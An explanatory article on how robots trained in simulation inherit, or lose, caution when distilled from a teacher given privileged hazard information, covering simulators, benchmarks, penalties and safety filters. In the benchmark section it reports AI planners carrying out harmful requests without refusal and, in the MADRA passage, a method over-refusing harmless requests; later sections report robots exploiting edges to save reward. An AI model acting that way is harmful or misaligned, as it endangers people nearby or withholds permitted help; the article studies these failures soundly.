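# Hazard information that exists only in simulation, and the caution lost when a robot is trained to imitate a teacher that had it

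## What a simulator knows and how a robot is trained on it

Researchers train many robots in simulation before running them on hardware, because a simulated fall breaks nothing and thousands of copies of a scene can run at once. The simulator also contains information about the scene that the real robot's sensors will not measure. Roboticists use the term "privileged information" for anything that is available during training, usually from the simulator's internal state, but not to the deployed robot.

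A common training method uses information available only in simulation, called privileged information, in two stages. The first stage trains a teacher, a controller that receives the privileged information. The second trains a student, the controller that will run on the robot, to reproduce the teacher's actions using only the robot's own sensor readings. This copying is called distillation. It raises a safety problem when the privileged information concerns hazards. A teacher that receives a pan's temperature can learn to keep its gripper off hot pans, but a student with only a camera has to copy that behaviour without receiving the temperature.

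### One kitchen, two descriptions

For example, a kitchen might have a cast-iron pan on a stove burner that somebody switched off a minute ago. An opaque bottle stands on the counter. A person in the hallway behind the wall is walking towards the door.

OmniGibson, a household simulator from Stanford, can store most of this. Its documentation page, Stanford's *Object States*, lists 34 kinds of state an object can have. Pose gives an object's position and orientation in scene coordinates. Temperature is a number, and MaxTemperature is the highest value the object has reached. HeatSourceOrSink records whether a burner is active. Filled compares the volume of liquid particles in a container with the container's volume, and ContactBodies returns the rigid bodies an object is touching. The project's knowledge base has an entry for the frying pan, Stanford's *frying_pan.n.01*, with "heatable" and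 "fillable" among its properties.

The simulator computes temperature with a small physical model. According to Stanford's *temperature*, which documents the code, at each step the program adds up the heat an object receives from active sources, moves the object's temperature back towards that of the room, and stores the result in degrees Celsius. The pan over the switched-off burner therefore has a definite temperature at every moment while it cools, and a researcher can give that number to a controller.

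Other simulators are coarser. Ai2's documentation for its household simulator AI2-THOR lists three possible temperatures for an object: Hot, Cold and Room Temperature. An object on a lit burner becomes Hot and returns to Room Temperature some time after it leaves the heat. A bottle or mug is either filled with a liquid or empty.

These records exist because developers chose to include them. In iGibson 2.0, another Stanford simulator, the developers annotated each class of object with the states that matter for household activities. Stanford's *Extended States and Logic States* gives a table as an example of an object whose temperature is not relevant to most of those activities. OmniGibson's list has no state for people. A simulator's information about a scene can therefore be incomplete, and a hazard that nobody annotated is missing from the teacher's input as well as the student's.

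Driving research better illustrates the case of the person behind the wall. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used the driving simulator CARLA to draw a 64-by-64-metre map of the area around the car at every moment, with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The positions come from the simulator, not a camera, so the map also shows a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

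| Fact | What a simulator can store | What a camera delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pan is | Exact position and orientation | Pixels, from which software estimates the position with some error |
| How hot the pan is | Degrees Celsius (OmniGibson) or one of three values (AI2-THOR) | Usually the same image, hot or cold |
| Whether the opaque bottle is full | Yes or no | The outside of the bottle |
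| What the gripper touches, and how hard | The bodies in contact and the contact forces | The gripper close to an object, often hiding the point of contact |
| Where a person is | Coordinates (CARLA) | The person, if nothing stands in between |

The second row needs a qualification because OmniGibson makes some heat visible. When an object passes a certain temperature, the simulator marks it as heated and draws steam rising from it, which a simulated camera can pick up. A dry cast-iron pan in a real kitchen gives off no steam at 200 °C, so a student that learned to rely on the drawn steam would lack that cue there. The gap between the simulator's data and what the camera shows can therefore be wider on the real robot than it looked in training.

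### State, observation and policy

A policy is the function that chooses the robot's next action, and today it is usually a neural network. The state is the complete description of the scene at one moment, including the pan's temperature and the person's coordinates. The observation is the robot's sensor data at that moment, which includes camera images, sometimes depth measurements, and proprioception (readings of the robot's own joints). A task is partially observable when the observation leaves out part of the state that matters for choosing a good action. For example, two kitchens that differ only in the temperature of a dry pan are different states but produce the same observation.

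A robot can act on its observation history as well as its current observation. The history is everything the robot has sensed and done so far in an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and it often holds more information than the current observation alone. For example, a robot can tell how fast a trolley is rolling from two images but not from one. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lecture notes that GPT helped to draft, Lee (2026) lists velocity, the kind of contact and a slowly changing payload as quantities that a policy with memory can infer in this way. Lee adds that the history must contain informative measurements. A longer history does not help if it only repeats the same uninformative image.

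### The two stages

The first stage produces the teacher, which can be trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a policy tries actions in the simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Mosbach and Behnke (2025), in *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning*, trained a robot arm and hand in this way to lift a requested object out of a cluttered bin. Their teacher received the exact corners of a box around the target object, the object's velocity, and a map of the heights of the surrounding clutter. It earned reward for bringing the fingers to the object, lifting it and carrying it to a goal position.

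Another way is to write the teacher by hand. CARLA's state gives an ordinary program enough information to drive the car, and Chen and colleagues started from such an autopilot. They recorded 100 of its drives, about four hours, and trained a neural network to imitate them from the map. This network then taught a second network, which received only the picture from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The autopilot could have taught the camera network directly, but recorded drives show only one action in each situation that happened to arise, whereas the network with the map can produce an action in any situation, and for every possible command at once.

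The second stage trains the student, and it goes round in a loop:

1. A policy, either the teacher or the student, acts in the simulator.
2. At each moment the program stores the student's observation history *h* and computes which action the teacher would take in the true state *s*. That action is the label.
3. An optimiser adjusts the student's parameters until its actions come as close as possible to the labels.

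In symbols, with π_T for the teacher, π_θ for the student with parameters θ, and D for the stored data, step 3 solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,h)\sim D}\, \lVert \pi_\theta(h) - \pi_T(s) \rVert .$$

The teacher's action depends on *s* and the student's only on *h*. The objective measures only the distance between the two actions, with no reward and no penalty for accidents.

The result depends heavily on who acts in step 1. If the teacher acts, the method is behaviour cloning, the oldest and simplest form of imitation. Because the teacher acts well, the data contain only situations that a good policy gets into. The student makes small errors that take it slightly off the teacher's path, where it has no examples and makes larger errors. For example, a robot arm that should pass 20 centimetres from the pan drifts to 15, then to 8, and its training data contain no examples that start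 from there.

DAgger (dataset aggregation), published by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell in 2011, addresses this. The student acts, the teacher labels the situations the student gets into, and the program adds these examples to the earlier ones and retrains the student on the whole collection. After a few rounds the data cover the student's own mistakes. They now include a label for the position 8 centimetres from a hot pan, and the labelled action is to move away from the pan. A human driver would be a poor teacher for this procedure, because the driver would have to say what to do in tens of thousands of odd positions. A teacher in a simulator can label each position with one evaluation of a network.

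Chen and colleagues trained with behaviour cloning first and then DAgger. DAgger alone reached the same final accuracy, but more slowly, so in their case behaviour cloning mainly saved time.

DAgger corrects which situations the student is trained on, but it does not change the student's input. The teacher may well carry on with its task eight centimetres from a cold pan but not from a hot one. If the images of the two pans are identical, the student receives contradictory labels for the same observation.

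### Why the method spread

According to Chen and colleagues, the main reason for training a teacher first is that training a policy directly from images mixes up "learning to see and learning to act". The teacher only has to learn to act. Its input is compact and exact, so it needs less experience to find good behaviour. The student then learns from examples that each come with a correct answer, and this supervised training is far more stable than reinforcement learning.

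Limited computing power is another reason to train in two stages. Mosbach and Behnke wanted their robot to find objects with SAM 2, a large image model that outlines whatever object a user points to. Running SAM 2 at every step of the first stage, which used reinforcement learning, would have taken an impractical amount of computing power, so they ran it only in the second, which needs less simulated experience. SAM 2 loses objects when the hand or the clutter covers them, so the student received a sequence of its outputs and had to work out from them where the object was.

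The camera-only student of Chen and colleagues was the first system to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark. That benchmark did not count collisions or red-light violations as failures, so a perfect score on it is not evidence of careful driving. On NoCrash, a benchmark in which a collision above a set force ends the trial as a failure, the student beat the previous best by 18 percentage points in dense traffic. In most conditions, it also committed traffic infractions at least ten times less often than the strongest earlier system. A student with one camera can clearly learn a good deal of safe driving from a teacher with a map. However, most of what matters on a road is in plain view, and these figures do not separate hidden pedestrians from visible ones.

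### From 2009 to 2026

In 2009 Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed a form of machine learning in which each training example comes with extra information, such as a teacher's comments, that the trained system will not have when it classifies new cases. They called it learning using privileged information, and robotics later adopted the term. In 2019, *Learning by cheating* applied the teacher and student arrangement to driving from camera images. The "cheating" is the teacher's use of information that the student does not get.

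The next influential version was *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), which trained a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms to walk. In simulation, the robot's controller received 17 numbers about its surroundings and its own body, including ground friction, payload and motor strength. An encoder compressed these into eight numbers that describe how the gait should change. The 17 numbers are not available on the real robot, so a second network learned to estimate the eight from the last half-second of joint readings and commands. As in DAgger, this network trained on data from the robot walking with the network's own imperfect estimates, because data from good walking alone would leave it unprepared for stumbles.

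This student copies an internal quantity of the teacher instead of its actions, but the logic is the same. The method works because the missing facts affect how the robot moves. The same command moves a leg a little differently on ice than on concrete, and differently again under a load, so the student can infer these conditions from the history of its commands and movements. Although its training included no stairs, the robot walked down a flight of them on a hiking trail in 70 percent of trials. A hot pan has no such effect on the joints of an arm that reaches past it, so the arm's history would not reveal the heat.

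NVIDIA's *Leveraging Privileged Information*, part of its course on the robot simulator Isaac Lab, presents the method as widely used, alongside another in which only a value estimator, not the policy, receives the privileged information. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built on the method in *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, training a humanoid robot to pick up, carry and drop boxes, barrels, bins and balls. Their teacher received each object's exact position, orientation and dimensions, while the student received depth images, joint readings and joystick commands. They combined DAgger's imitation objective with a reward, and raised the reward's weight until it made up 90 percent of the total for the last 20,000 rounds of training.

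Lee's notes also recommend the two-stage method, but warn about its limits. If the teacher relies on a fact that the student cannot infer from its observation history, "exact imitation may be impossible", and the student needs either an additional sensor or a response that is robust to not knowing the fact. Whether the pan's temperature is such a fact depends on what the robot has already sensed. The robot has good evidence that the pan is hot if its camera recorded the glowing burner a minute earlier, but almost none if it has just entered the kitchen.

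## Which hazards a robot's sensors can reveal

A student can react to a hazard only if its observations contain some evidence of it. A probability describes how much evidence there is. Let *Z* equal 1 when the hazard is present and 0 when it is absent, and let *h* be the student's observation history. The quantity that matters is

$$P(Z=1 \mid h),$$

the probability that the hazard is present, given that history. A hazard is easy to detect if this number comes out close to 1 whenever the hazard is there and close to 0 whenever it is not. If the number is 0.3 in both cases, the student cannot tell them apart, however good its neural network is.

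Bayes' rule shows where the number comes from:

$$\frac{P(Z=1\mid h)}{P(Z=0\mid h)} = \frac{P(Z=1)}{P(Z=0)} \times \frac{P(h\mid Z=1)}{P(h\mid Z=0)}.$$

The left side is the odds of the hazard after the robot has looked. The right side is the odds before it looked, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how often this history occurs with the hazard and without it. As an invented example, suppose that 30 percent of pans on hobs are hot. If hot and cold pans produce the same images, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30 percent however long the camera looks. Now suppose that the camera recorded a glowing burner a minute ago, as it would for 90 percent of hot pans and 5 percent of cold ones. The likelihood ratio is then 18, and the probability rises to about 89 percent. Mutual information summarizes this evidence, averaged over all scenes, as a single number.

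For a student trained in simulation, the starting figure of 30 percent is the share of pans that the scene generator makes hot. If a researcher heats half the pans so that the teacher encounters the hazard often, the student will learn odds that are wrong for a real kitchen.

### Five grades of detectability

Hazards fall into five grades, according to what it would take to settle whether they are present:

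1. Visible: the current observation settles it. A gas flame is burning under the pan, in full view of the camera.
2. Inferable: the current observation does not settle it, but the history does. A person has just walked behind a shelf, and the image now shows only the shelf.
3. Discoverable: nothing so far settles it, but the robot could take an action that would. It could move its camera to a second viewpoint, or lift an opaque bottle to feel its weight.
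4. Likely: no action open to the robot settles it, but the context changes the odds. A pan on a hob is hot more often than a pan on a shelf.
5. Undetectable: no observation, context or action changes the odds. Two cut cables hang from the same ceiling box and look alike, and one of them is live.

Only visible, inferable and discoverable hazards are detectable. A student with enough memory and the right behaviour could in principle learn what its teacher knows about them. With a likely hazard, the student can learn how probable the hazard is but not whether it is present. For the two cables, it knows only the average risk across all such cables, although it could still treat every bare wire as live, which requires no detection.

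A student with memory can infer that a person who walked behind a shelf is still there, while a student that receives one image at a time can only judge whether someone is likely to be there. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much earlier images help vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The test includes 540 tasks in which a model receives two to eight images of a robot at work and must choose a safe response. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a fully correct response in 57.4 percent of these tasks with the whole sequence, but in 43.1 percent with only the latest image. Shuffling the earlier images lowered its score almost as much as removing them. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 13.1 percent with the whole sequence and 12.0 percent with only the latest image, so a model can have the earlier images and still gain little from them.

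### Three other reasons for missing a hazard

A robot can also miss a hazard that its sensors detect. One cause is that its model fails to recognize a hazard visible in the image. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, showed models a scene and a proposed action, such as watering a plant above a power strip, and asked them to identify the danger. The largest open model in their comparison named the hazard correctly 26.7 percent of the time on a hand-curated test set. A better model could identify the hazard more often from the same images, because the information it needs, such as the power strip, is already in them.

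In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models plan household tasks in OmniGibson, and scored the models on how many of the safety conditions that came up they met. GPT-4o met 61.5 percent when given a general reminder to think about safety, and 91.2 percent when the prompt listed the conditions. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is noticing risks. However, a listed condition such as "the stains are removed" also gives the model a fact that the images may not show. In a better test of this conclusion, they supplied the positions of objects already in view, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for naming risks rose from 47.8 to 65.7 percent. Since this revealed no hidden objects, much of the evidence the model had missed must already have been in the images.

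Recognising a hazard does not guarantee a safe plan. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many agents tested on it perceived the hazard but still planned unsafely.

Unfamiliar conditions are another cause. A student trained in bright simulated kitchens may overlook a knife in a dim one, even though the camera still records the knife's outline. More varied training scenes would help with this, but not with the two identical pans. One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine giving the student unlimited training examples from its own sensors, in the kind of place where it will work. Recognition errors and errors from unfamiliar scenes would shrink towards zero, but the uncertainty in P(Z=1 | h) would remain, because no learner can learn more about Z from *h* than that probability.

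A pedestrian standing in plain view on the kerb may step into the road two seconds from now, and the camera will show the step as soon as it happens. If the simulator moves its pedestrians at random, the teacher has no more warning than the student. It has to slow down for pedestrians on kerbs in general, and the student can copy that. If the simulator instead moves pedestrians by a fixed script and gives the teacher the script, their future movements are privileged information too. The pedestrian behind the parked van in CARLA differs because the teacher's map already includes that person's position.

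### Hard cases

An induction hob heats the pan directly with a magnetic field, so the camera has no glowing burner to record. The control panel may still show a power setting. If the robot has seen the panel, the hot pan is inferable, but if something blocked its view, the pan is only likely to be hot. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, use an induction cooker to illustrate another danger, switching it on under an empty pot. A camera above the pot can see that it is empty. A camera at the side sees only the wall of the pot, but the hazard is discoverable because the robot can raise the camera or, if there is a lid, lift it.

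A glass of water at 95 °C can look much like a glass of cold water. Its vapour may be visible against a dark cupboard but almost invisible against a window. If the robot saw somebody fill the glass from a kettle, it can infer that the water is hot, but this evidence becomes less reliable as the water cools. If the glass was already on the table when the robot came in, and no vapour is visible, the robot can only judge from context. For example, a full kettle next to the glass would make it slightly more likely that the water is hot.

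A hazard should count as discoverable only if the robot can reveal it without causing the harm. Opening a closed door would reveal a person behind it, but the door might hit them. Touching a bare wire to find out whether it is live has the same problem. Knocking, or opening the door by a few centimetres, would be acceptable ways to find out. Whether a student learns to take such actions from a teacher that doesn't need them is a separate question.

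The last case is the same pan, equally hot, with and without steam. Steam makes the hazard visible, and without it the pan is only likely to be hot, so the grade applies to a hazard in a particular situation and not to hot pans in general. Missing steam is also weak evidence that the pan is cold, and its strength depends on how often hot pans steam. If 40 percent of the hot pans give off steam in the earlier invented kitchen, where 30 percent of pans on hobs are hot, a pan without steam still has about a 20 percent chance of being hot. In a simulator that draws steam over every heated pan, as OmniGibson does above a set temperature, that chance is zero. A student trained there would treat every pan without steam as cold, and in the kitchen it would be wrong about one in five of them.

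### How the sensors change the grade

All of these grades assume a particular robot. A different set of sensors can move the same hazard up or down:

| Hazard | With one colour camera | With an additional sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, dry pan | Likely | Visible to a thermal camera, although shiny metal can read cooler than it is |
| Opaque bottle that is full and may spill | Likely | Discoverable by lifting it, with a force sensor in the wrist |
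| Person behind a closed door | Discoverable by opening the door a few centimetres | Inferable from recent footsteps, with a microphone |
| Live wire that looks like a dead one | Undetectable | Discoverable with a voltage tester that works without contact |

Only the deployed robot's sensors count. If researchers use a thermal camera in training and then remove it, the pan stays in the "likely" row. The sensor's position also matters, because the pan leaves a wrist camera's view when the gripper closes in, and the student then depends on memory.

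### What the safety benchmarks contain

Researchers now test the safety of household robots with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of these tests use language or vision-language models as planners, not students distilled from a teacher. They still determine which hazards count as a fair test. Sun and Zhang give the most explicit definition. They separate hazards that a model can recognise from the instruction from hazards that it can recognise only by looking at the scene. Let *I* be the instruction, *K* the model's world knowledge and *O* its observation, and let *r* be 1 if the information in brackets is enough to conclude that carrying out the instruction is unsafe. A hazard that depends on the scene, which they call environment-grounded, satisfies

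$$r(I,K)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad r(I,K,O)=1.$$

Their example is a request to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. An undetectable hazard has r(I, K, O) = 0, so it falls outside the definition. A pan that is hot with a probability of 30 percent is also excluded, because the information is not enough to conclude anything. Excluding these cases is reasonable if the aim is to test judgement, since it would be odd to fault a model for missing something that no input contained. But a perfect score would then be no evidence of how a model handles hidden hazards.

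Sun and Zhang tested three models that write and run control code for a robot arm, on 36 tasks. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation. On tasks where a harmless-sounding instruction leads to harm, the arm reached an unsafe state in 71 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and its settings. These results do not show whether the models missed the danger or noticed it and went ahead, because the models also carried out openly harmful requests, such as writing a prohibited slogan.

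Cui and colleagues built their test in a way that largely excludes undetectable hazards, although their definition of a hazard does not. They generated videos of risky scenes, rejected frames in which something hid a key object, and removed examples that lacked the necessary visual evidence. In one case the reviewers kept the judgement that a pan was hot but deleted the claim that a blue flame was visible, because the pan hid the place where the flame would be.

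*EmbodiSafety* comes close to testing for hidden hazards by letting a model ask a question before acting when necessary information is missing. Asking is the correct response in 300 of the 1,632 tasks, but not all of these involve hidden hazards, because some of the missing information concerns ambiguous instructions. The best models are fairly good at asking when they should. In the tasks with image sequences that called for a question, GPT-6 Astra chose a different response in only 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 87.8 percent for the open model Qwen3.5-35B. The models work from fixed images, so they cannot look behind objects or touch them.

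*IS-Bench* has the widest range of grades. An agent that has to put an apple on a plate finds out that the plate is dirty only after opening the cabinet, so the hazard is discoverable. About three quarters of the 388 risks require a follow-up action, such as turning off a stove after using it, and the agent can often infer these from the list of its own past actions. Another rule is that a container of hot liquid must cool before it goes on a wooden or plastic surface. The scoring program checks conditions like this one against the simulator's state, so an agent could in principle lose points for heat that no image showed. An agent that always unplugs an appliance before moving it will satisfy the rule requiring this without knowing whether the appliance is live.

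Three features of *IS-Bench* limit what it can show about hidden hazards. Its agents receive images from five cameras, one above the scene and four around it, which give a better view than most robots have. Its reference plans show that each task has a safe solution, but GPT-4o drafted them with the safety conditions in its prompt, and Lu and colleagues then had people check every plan in the simulator. A working plan therefore proves that somebody who knows about the hazard can avoid it, but not that the images reveal it. The simulation also contains no human activity, so it cannot test hazards like the person behind the door.

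*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) hardly tests whether a robot can detect hazards, because its instructions describe most of them, such as a request to put a fork in a toaster that is switched on. The researchers withheld what they call privileged information, including the hidden contents of containers and exact object positions, so that the tasks would not become trivial. But five of the nine agents they tested received the simulator's list of visible objects instead of an image, and another used no live visual input. The most cautious agent rejected 10 percent of the detailed hazardous instructions, which shows poor judgement about the text it was given.

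Scoring rules can penalize caution about unseen hazards. In *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025), several language models debate whether an instruction is safe, while another model grades their arguments. The grader marks an argument down if it relies on a "broken wire" that the instruction does not mention. This is reasonable because a simpler method that prompted a model to reason about safety refused up to 40 percent of harmless household requests. But a robot that cannot see whether a wire is broken may have good reason to worry about it, and the grader would still mark down an argument based on that worry.

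None of these tests deliberately pairs two scenes that look the same but differ in their hidden state. Cui and colleagues reuse most of their single images with several instructions. Choi and colleagues change the action or remove the hazard from the picture, which also changes the image. If a test paired a hot pan with a cold one that looked identical, the model would need one response acceptable for both, and its score would depend on how it weighed a burn against an unnecessary delay.

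## How a teacher that knows the hazards becomes cautious

Receiving a pan's temperature does not by itself make a teacher careful. If the reward is only for carrying the pan to the sink, the teacher gets the same reward whether or not the pan burns the gripper. Designers account for burns by adding a penalty to the reward, limiting the average harm the policy may cause, writing a rule, or adding a filter that corrects the policy's commands.

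### Penalties

A penalty subtracts points when something unsafe happens:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - w\,c(s,a).$$

Here *r* is the task reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *c* is the cost, a number the simulator assigns to an unsafe event, such as 1 for touching a hot pan and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the weight *w*. Since the simulator computes *c* from the full state, it can penalize a burn that no camera would show.

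Choosing the penalty weight is hard. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker, staying out of lava and keeping some energy in reserve. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker and lava requirements, two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and still did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 did. The agent ignored the requirements when the weights were too low and neglected the goal when they were too high.

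Mosbach and Behnke ran into a similar problem with their object-retrieving arm. Penalties for hard contact stopped the teacher from exploring, so they instead ended the episode whenever the contact force passed a threshold. Ending an episode forfeits the reward the teacher would still have earned. This loss is small early in training, when the teacher earns little, and grows as the teacher gets better at the task, so the pressure to be careful grows too.

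### A limit on expected cost

A constrained decision process keeps the cost out of the reward and puts a ceiling on it:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

*J_r* is the expected total reward of policy π over an episode, *J_c* is its expected total cost, and *d* is the budget. If each collision has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.01 allows an average of one collision in a hundred trips. The designer now chooses a collision rate, which is easier to reason about than a weight.

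One way to solve the problem uses a Lagrange multiplier. The policy trains on the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, as it would with a fixed penalty, but the program keeps adjusting the multiplier. While the policy collides more often than the budget allows, the multiplier rises, and each collision lowers the training reward by more. When the policy is under budget, the multiplier falls and the task reward counts for more.

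*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every policy that is best without the cost limit would exceed it, then every policy that is best under the limit has an expected cost of exactly the limit, *d*. If a policy's expected cost were below *d*, mixing in a little of an unconstrained best policy's behaviour would earn more reward and still respect the limit, so the original policy could not be the best. The theorem applies to finite problems and assumes that any policy can be chosen, but a neural network may be unable to represent the best one. Fan and colleagues also observe that standard training methods often stop short of the limit. A trained teacher can therefore end up somewhat more careful than the limit requires, but only because training was imperfect.

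The limit also applies to an average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet such a limit in expectation and still take individual unsafe actions. A policy that averages one collision in a hundred trips may have that collision at full speed.

### Rules and filters

A programmer can also code the caution directly. A program that reads the simulator's state can brake whenever a pedestrian's path will cross the car's within three seconds, or keep the gripper at least 15 centimetres from anything hotter than 50 °C. Training does not weaken these thresholds, because the programmer fixed them. The programmer can even include a rule that ignores the privileged facts, such as slowing down beside every parked van.

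A safety filter checks the commands of a policy that already exists. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes two components: a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied to cruise control and lane keeping. The designer picks a function *b*(*s*) that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. A command *u* is acceptable if

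$$\dot b(s,u) \ge -\alpha(b(s)),$$

where the left side is the rate at which *b* changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A simple choice is α(*b*) = γ*b*, with γ a positive constant. Far from the boundary *b* is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. At the boundary the right side is zero and *b* may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. Some earlier versions did not let *b* fall anywhere, which Ames and colleagues considered too restrictive for a robot well inside the safe region.

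At every control step the filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot b(s,u) \ge -\alpha(b(s)).$$

The filter takes the policy's command *u_ref* and finds the closest command that satisfies the condition. If *u_ref* already satisfies it, the filter leaves it unchanged. Ames and colleagues add the task goal to the same optimization problem as a soft constraint and keep safety as a hard one, so safety takes priority when the two conflict.

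For example, suppose that a robot drives straight towards a person *x* metres away and must never come closer than half a metre. The barrier is *b* = *x* − 0.5. If the robot moves at speed *v* and the person walks towards it at speed *v_p*, then *b* shrinks at the rate *v* + *v_p*. With γ equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes

$$v \le x - 0.5 - v_p.$$

The policy's command is 1.2 metres per second throughout. The filter changes it as follows:

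| Distance to the person | *b* | Speed if the person stands still | Speed if the person approaches at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 | 1.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | 0.5 m/s | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0.5 m/s backwards |

This assumes the robot can set its speed instantly. A real robot sets force or acceleration, which takes time to affect the distance, so the barrier has to allow for braking. One way is to subtract the braking distance from *b*. For a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, that distance is 0.72 metres, and the boundary moves out to 1.22 metres from a stationary person.

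According to *Physical AI*, a filter needs fresh estimates of the state, with justified bounds on their error. In a simulator, a teacher's filter has the exact state at every step, so it can slow the robot at a doorway that somebody is about to come through. If the hallway is empty, the filter's optimisation problem contains no person and no constraint, and the robot goes through the same doorway at 1.2 metres per second.

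### Avoidance without precaution

Slowing down at the doorway because somebody is coming is avoidance, which means acting differently because a hazard is known to be present. Precaution means acting safely because a hazard might be present, without knowing whether it is. Someone who has just walked into the building would slow down at the doorway in both cases. A teacher that learns by reward from exact state learns avoidance and has no reason to learn precaution, for these reasons:

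1. The teacher's input settles whether the hazard is present.
2. If the hazard is absent, extra distance or a slower pace prevents no harm but still costs time or energy.
3. Training favours whatever earns more reward, so it removes that expense.
4. Neither a penalty nor a cost limit pushes the other way, because the simulator charges for harm and passing close to a safe object does none.

Let *Z* be 1 if the hazard is present and 0 if it is absent, and let *c*(*a*, *Z*) be the cost of action *a*. The teacher picks the action that maximises *r*(*a*) − *w* *c*(*a*, *Z*), where *r* rewards speed and *w* is the weight on the cost. When *Z* is 0, every action has zero cost, so the teacher takes the fastest one, whatever the value of *w*. A policy given only the probability *p* of the hazard would instead maximise *r*(*a*) − *w* *p* *c*(*a*, 1), and would slow down whenever *w* times *p* was large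 enough.

Suppose that one parked van in a hundred hides a pedestrian who is about to step out, and that a car passing at full speed will hit them. Slowing down prevents the collision, but the driver loses 2 points for the delay. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 points. A driver who cannot see behind the vans should slow down at all of them, because keeping up speed would lose an average of 10 points per van. A teacher whose map shows the pedestrians slows down only for the van that hides one, and passes the other 99 at 50 kilometres an hour with half a metre to spare. It never hits anyone, and it loses an average of 0.02 points per van, compared with 2 for the careful driver.

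The teacher behaves similarly in the kitchen. If the pan is at 21 °C, the teacher grips the rim because it is nearest. If the pan is at 180 °C, the teacher reaches around for the handle or leaves the pan to cool. Both actions are correct given the temperature, but a researcher who watched only the hot pans would conclude that the teacher was careful around all cookware.

In *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*, Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) saw a margin disappear in this way. They gave a teacher exact measurements of the surrounding terrain and trained it to move a four-legged robot over gaps, steps, hurdles and tilted ramps. On difficult obstacles, the robot tended to step very close to the edges because this saved energy, so the researchers added a penalty for every foot that landed within 5 centimetres of an edge.

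In simulation, robots trained without the penalty got slightly further along the course (0.99 against 0.98, where 1 is the whole course), although they stepped on edges more than twice as often. On the real robot, which has a noisy depth camera and imprecise motors, the version trained without the penalty sometimes missed the edge and fell. The hardware tests had only five runs per setting, and the edge was never hidden from the teacher. They are evidence that training removes a safety margin that prevents no harm in the simulator. The same incentive applies to hazards that only the teacher can detect, but the tests provide no evidence about those.

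Other researchers have had to add the same margin by hand. In *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024), a simulated robot learned to exploit the edge when leaping, so the designers placed virtual obstacles there and penalised the robot for entering them. *Walking with Terrain Reconstruction* (2024) applies a full penalty within 2.5 centimetres of an edge and half that penalty between 2.5 and 5 centimetres. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), the penalty also grows with the speed of the foot. The designers set these margins knowing that a real foot lands less precisely than a simulated one.

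Two of the four premises have exceptions. The first fails when even the simulator's state doesn't determine what happens next, as with a pedestrian on the kerb whose next step is random, and the teacher does learn precaution in that case. The fourth depends on how the designer defines the penalties. An edge penalty applies at every edge, whether or not the robot would have fallen, and a designer could likewise penalise speed beside every parked van. The teacher would then slow down for all of them. But that caution would come from the designer's guess about the average danger, and it would be the same outside a school as in an empty car park unless the designer set different penalties for the two.

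More refined penalties follow the hazard even more closely. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion planner for cars, uses a Lagrange multiplier that varies with the state. It is zero where the car is safe, finite on the boundary of the safe region, and infinite where no safe option remains. For a teacher with the map, the multiplier would be zero beside a van that hides nobody, provided nothing else was nearby.

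### Do noise and heavier penalties restore the margin?

Researchers add noise and random pushes to the simulation, vary its physics and raise the penalties, and a teacher trained in those conditions keeps its distance from hazards that are in its input. Suppose that the gripper's position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A gripper that aims to pass 2 centimetres from a hot pan will touch it about 2.3 percent of the time, and one that aims for 3 centimetres will touch it about 0.13 percent of the time. A heavy enough penalty makes the extra centimetre worthwhile. Beside a cold pan the same errors cause the same contacts, but these carry no penalty, so the teacher gains nothing from the extra centimetre however heavily hot contacts are penalised.

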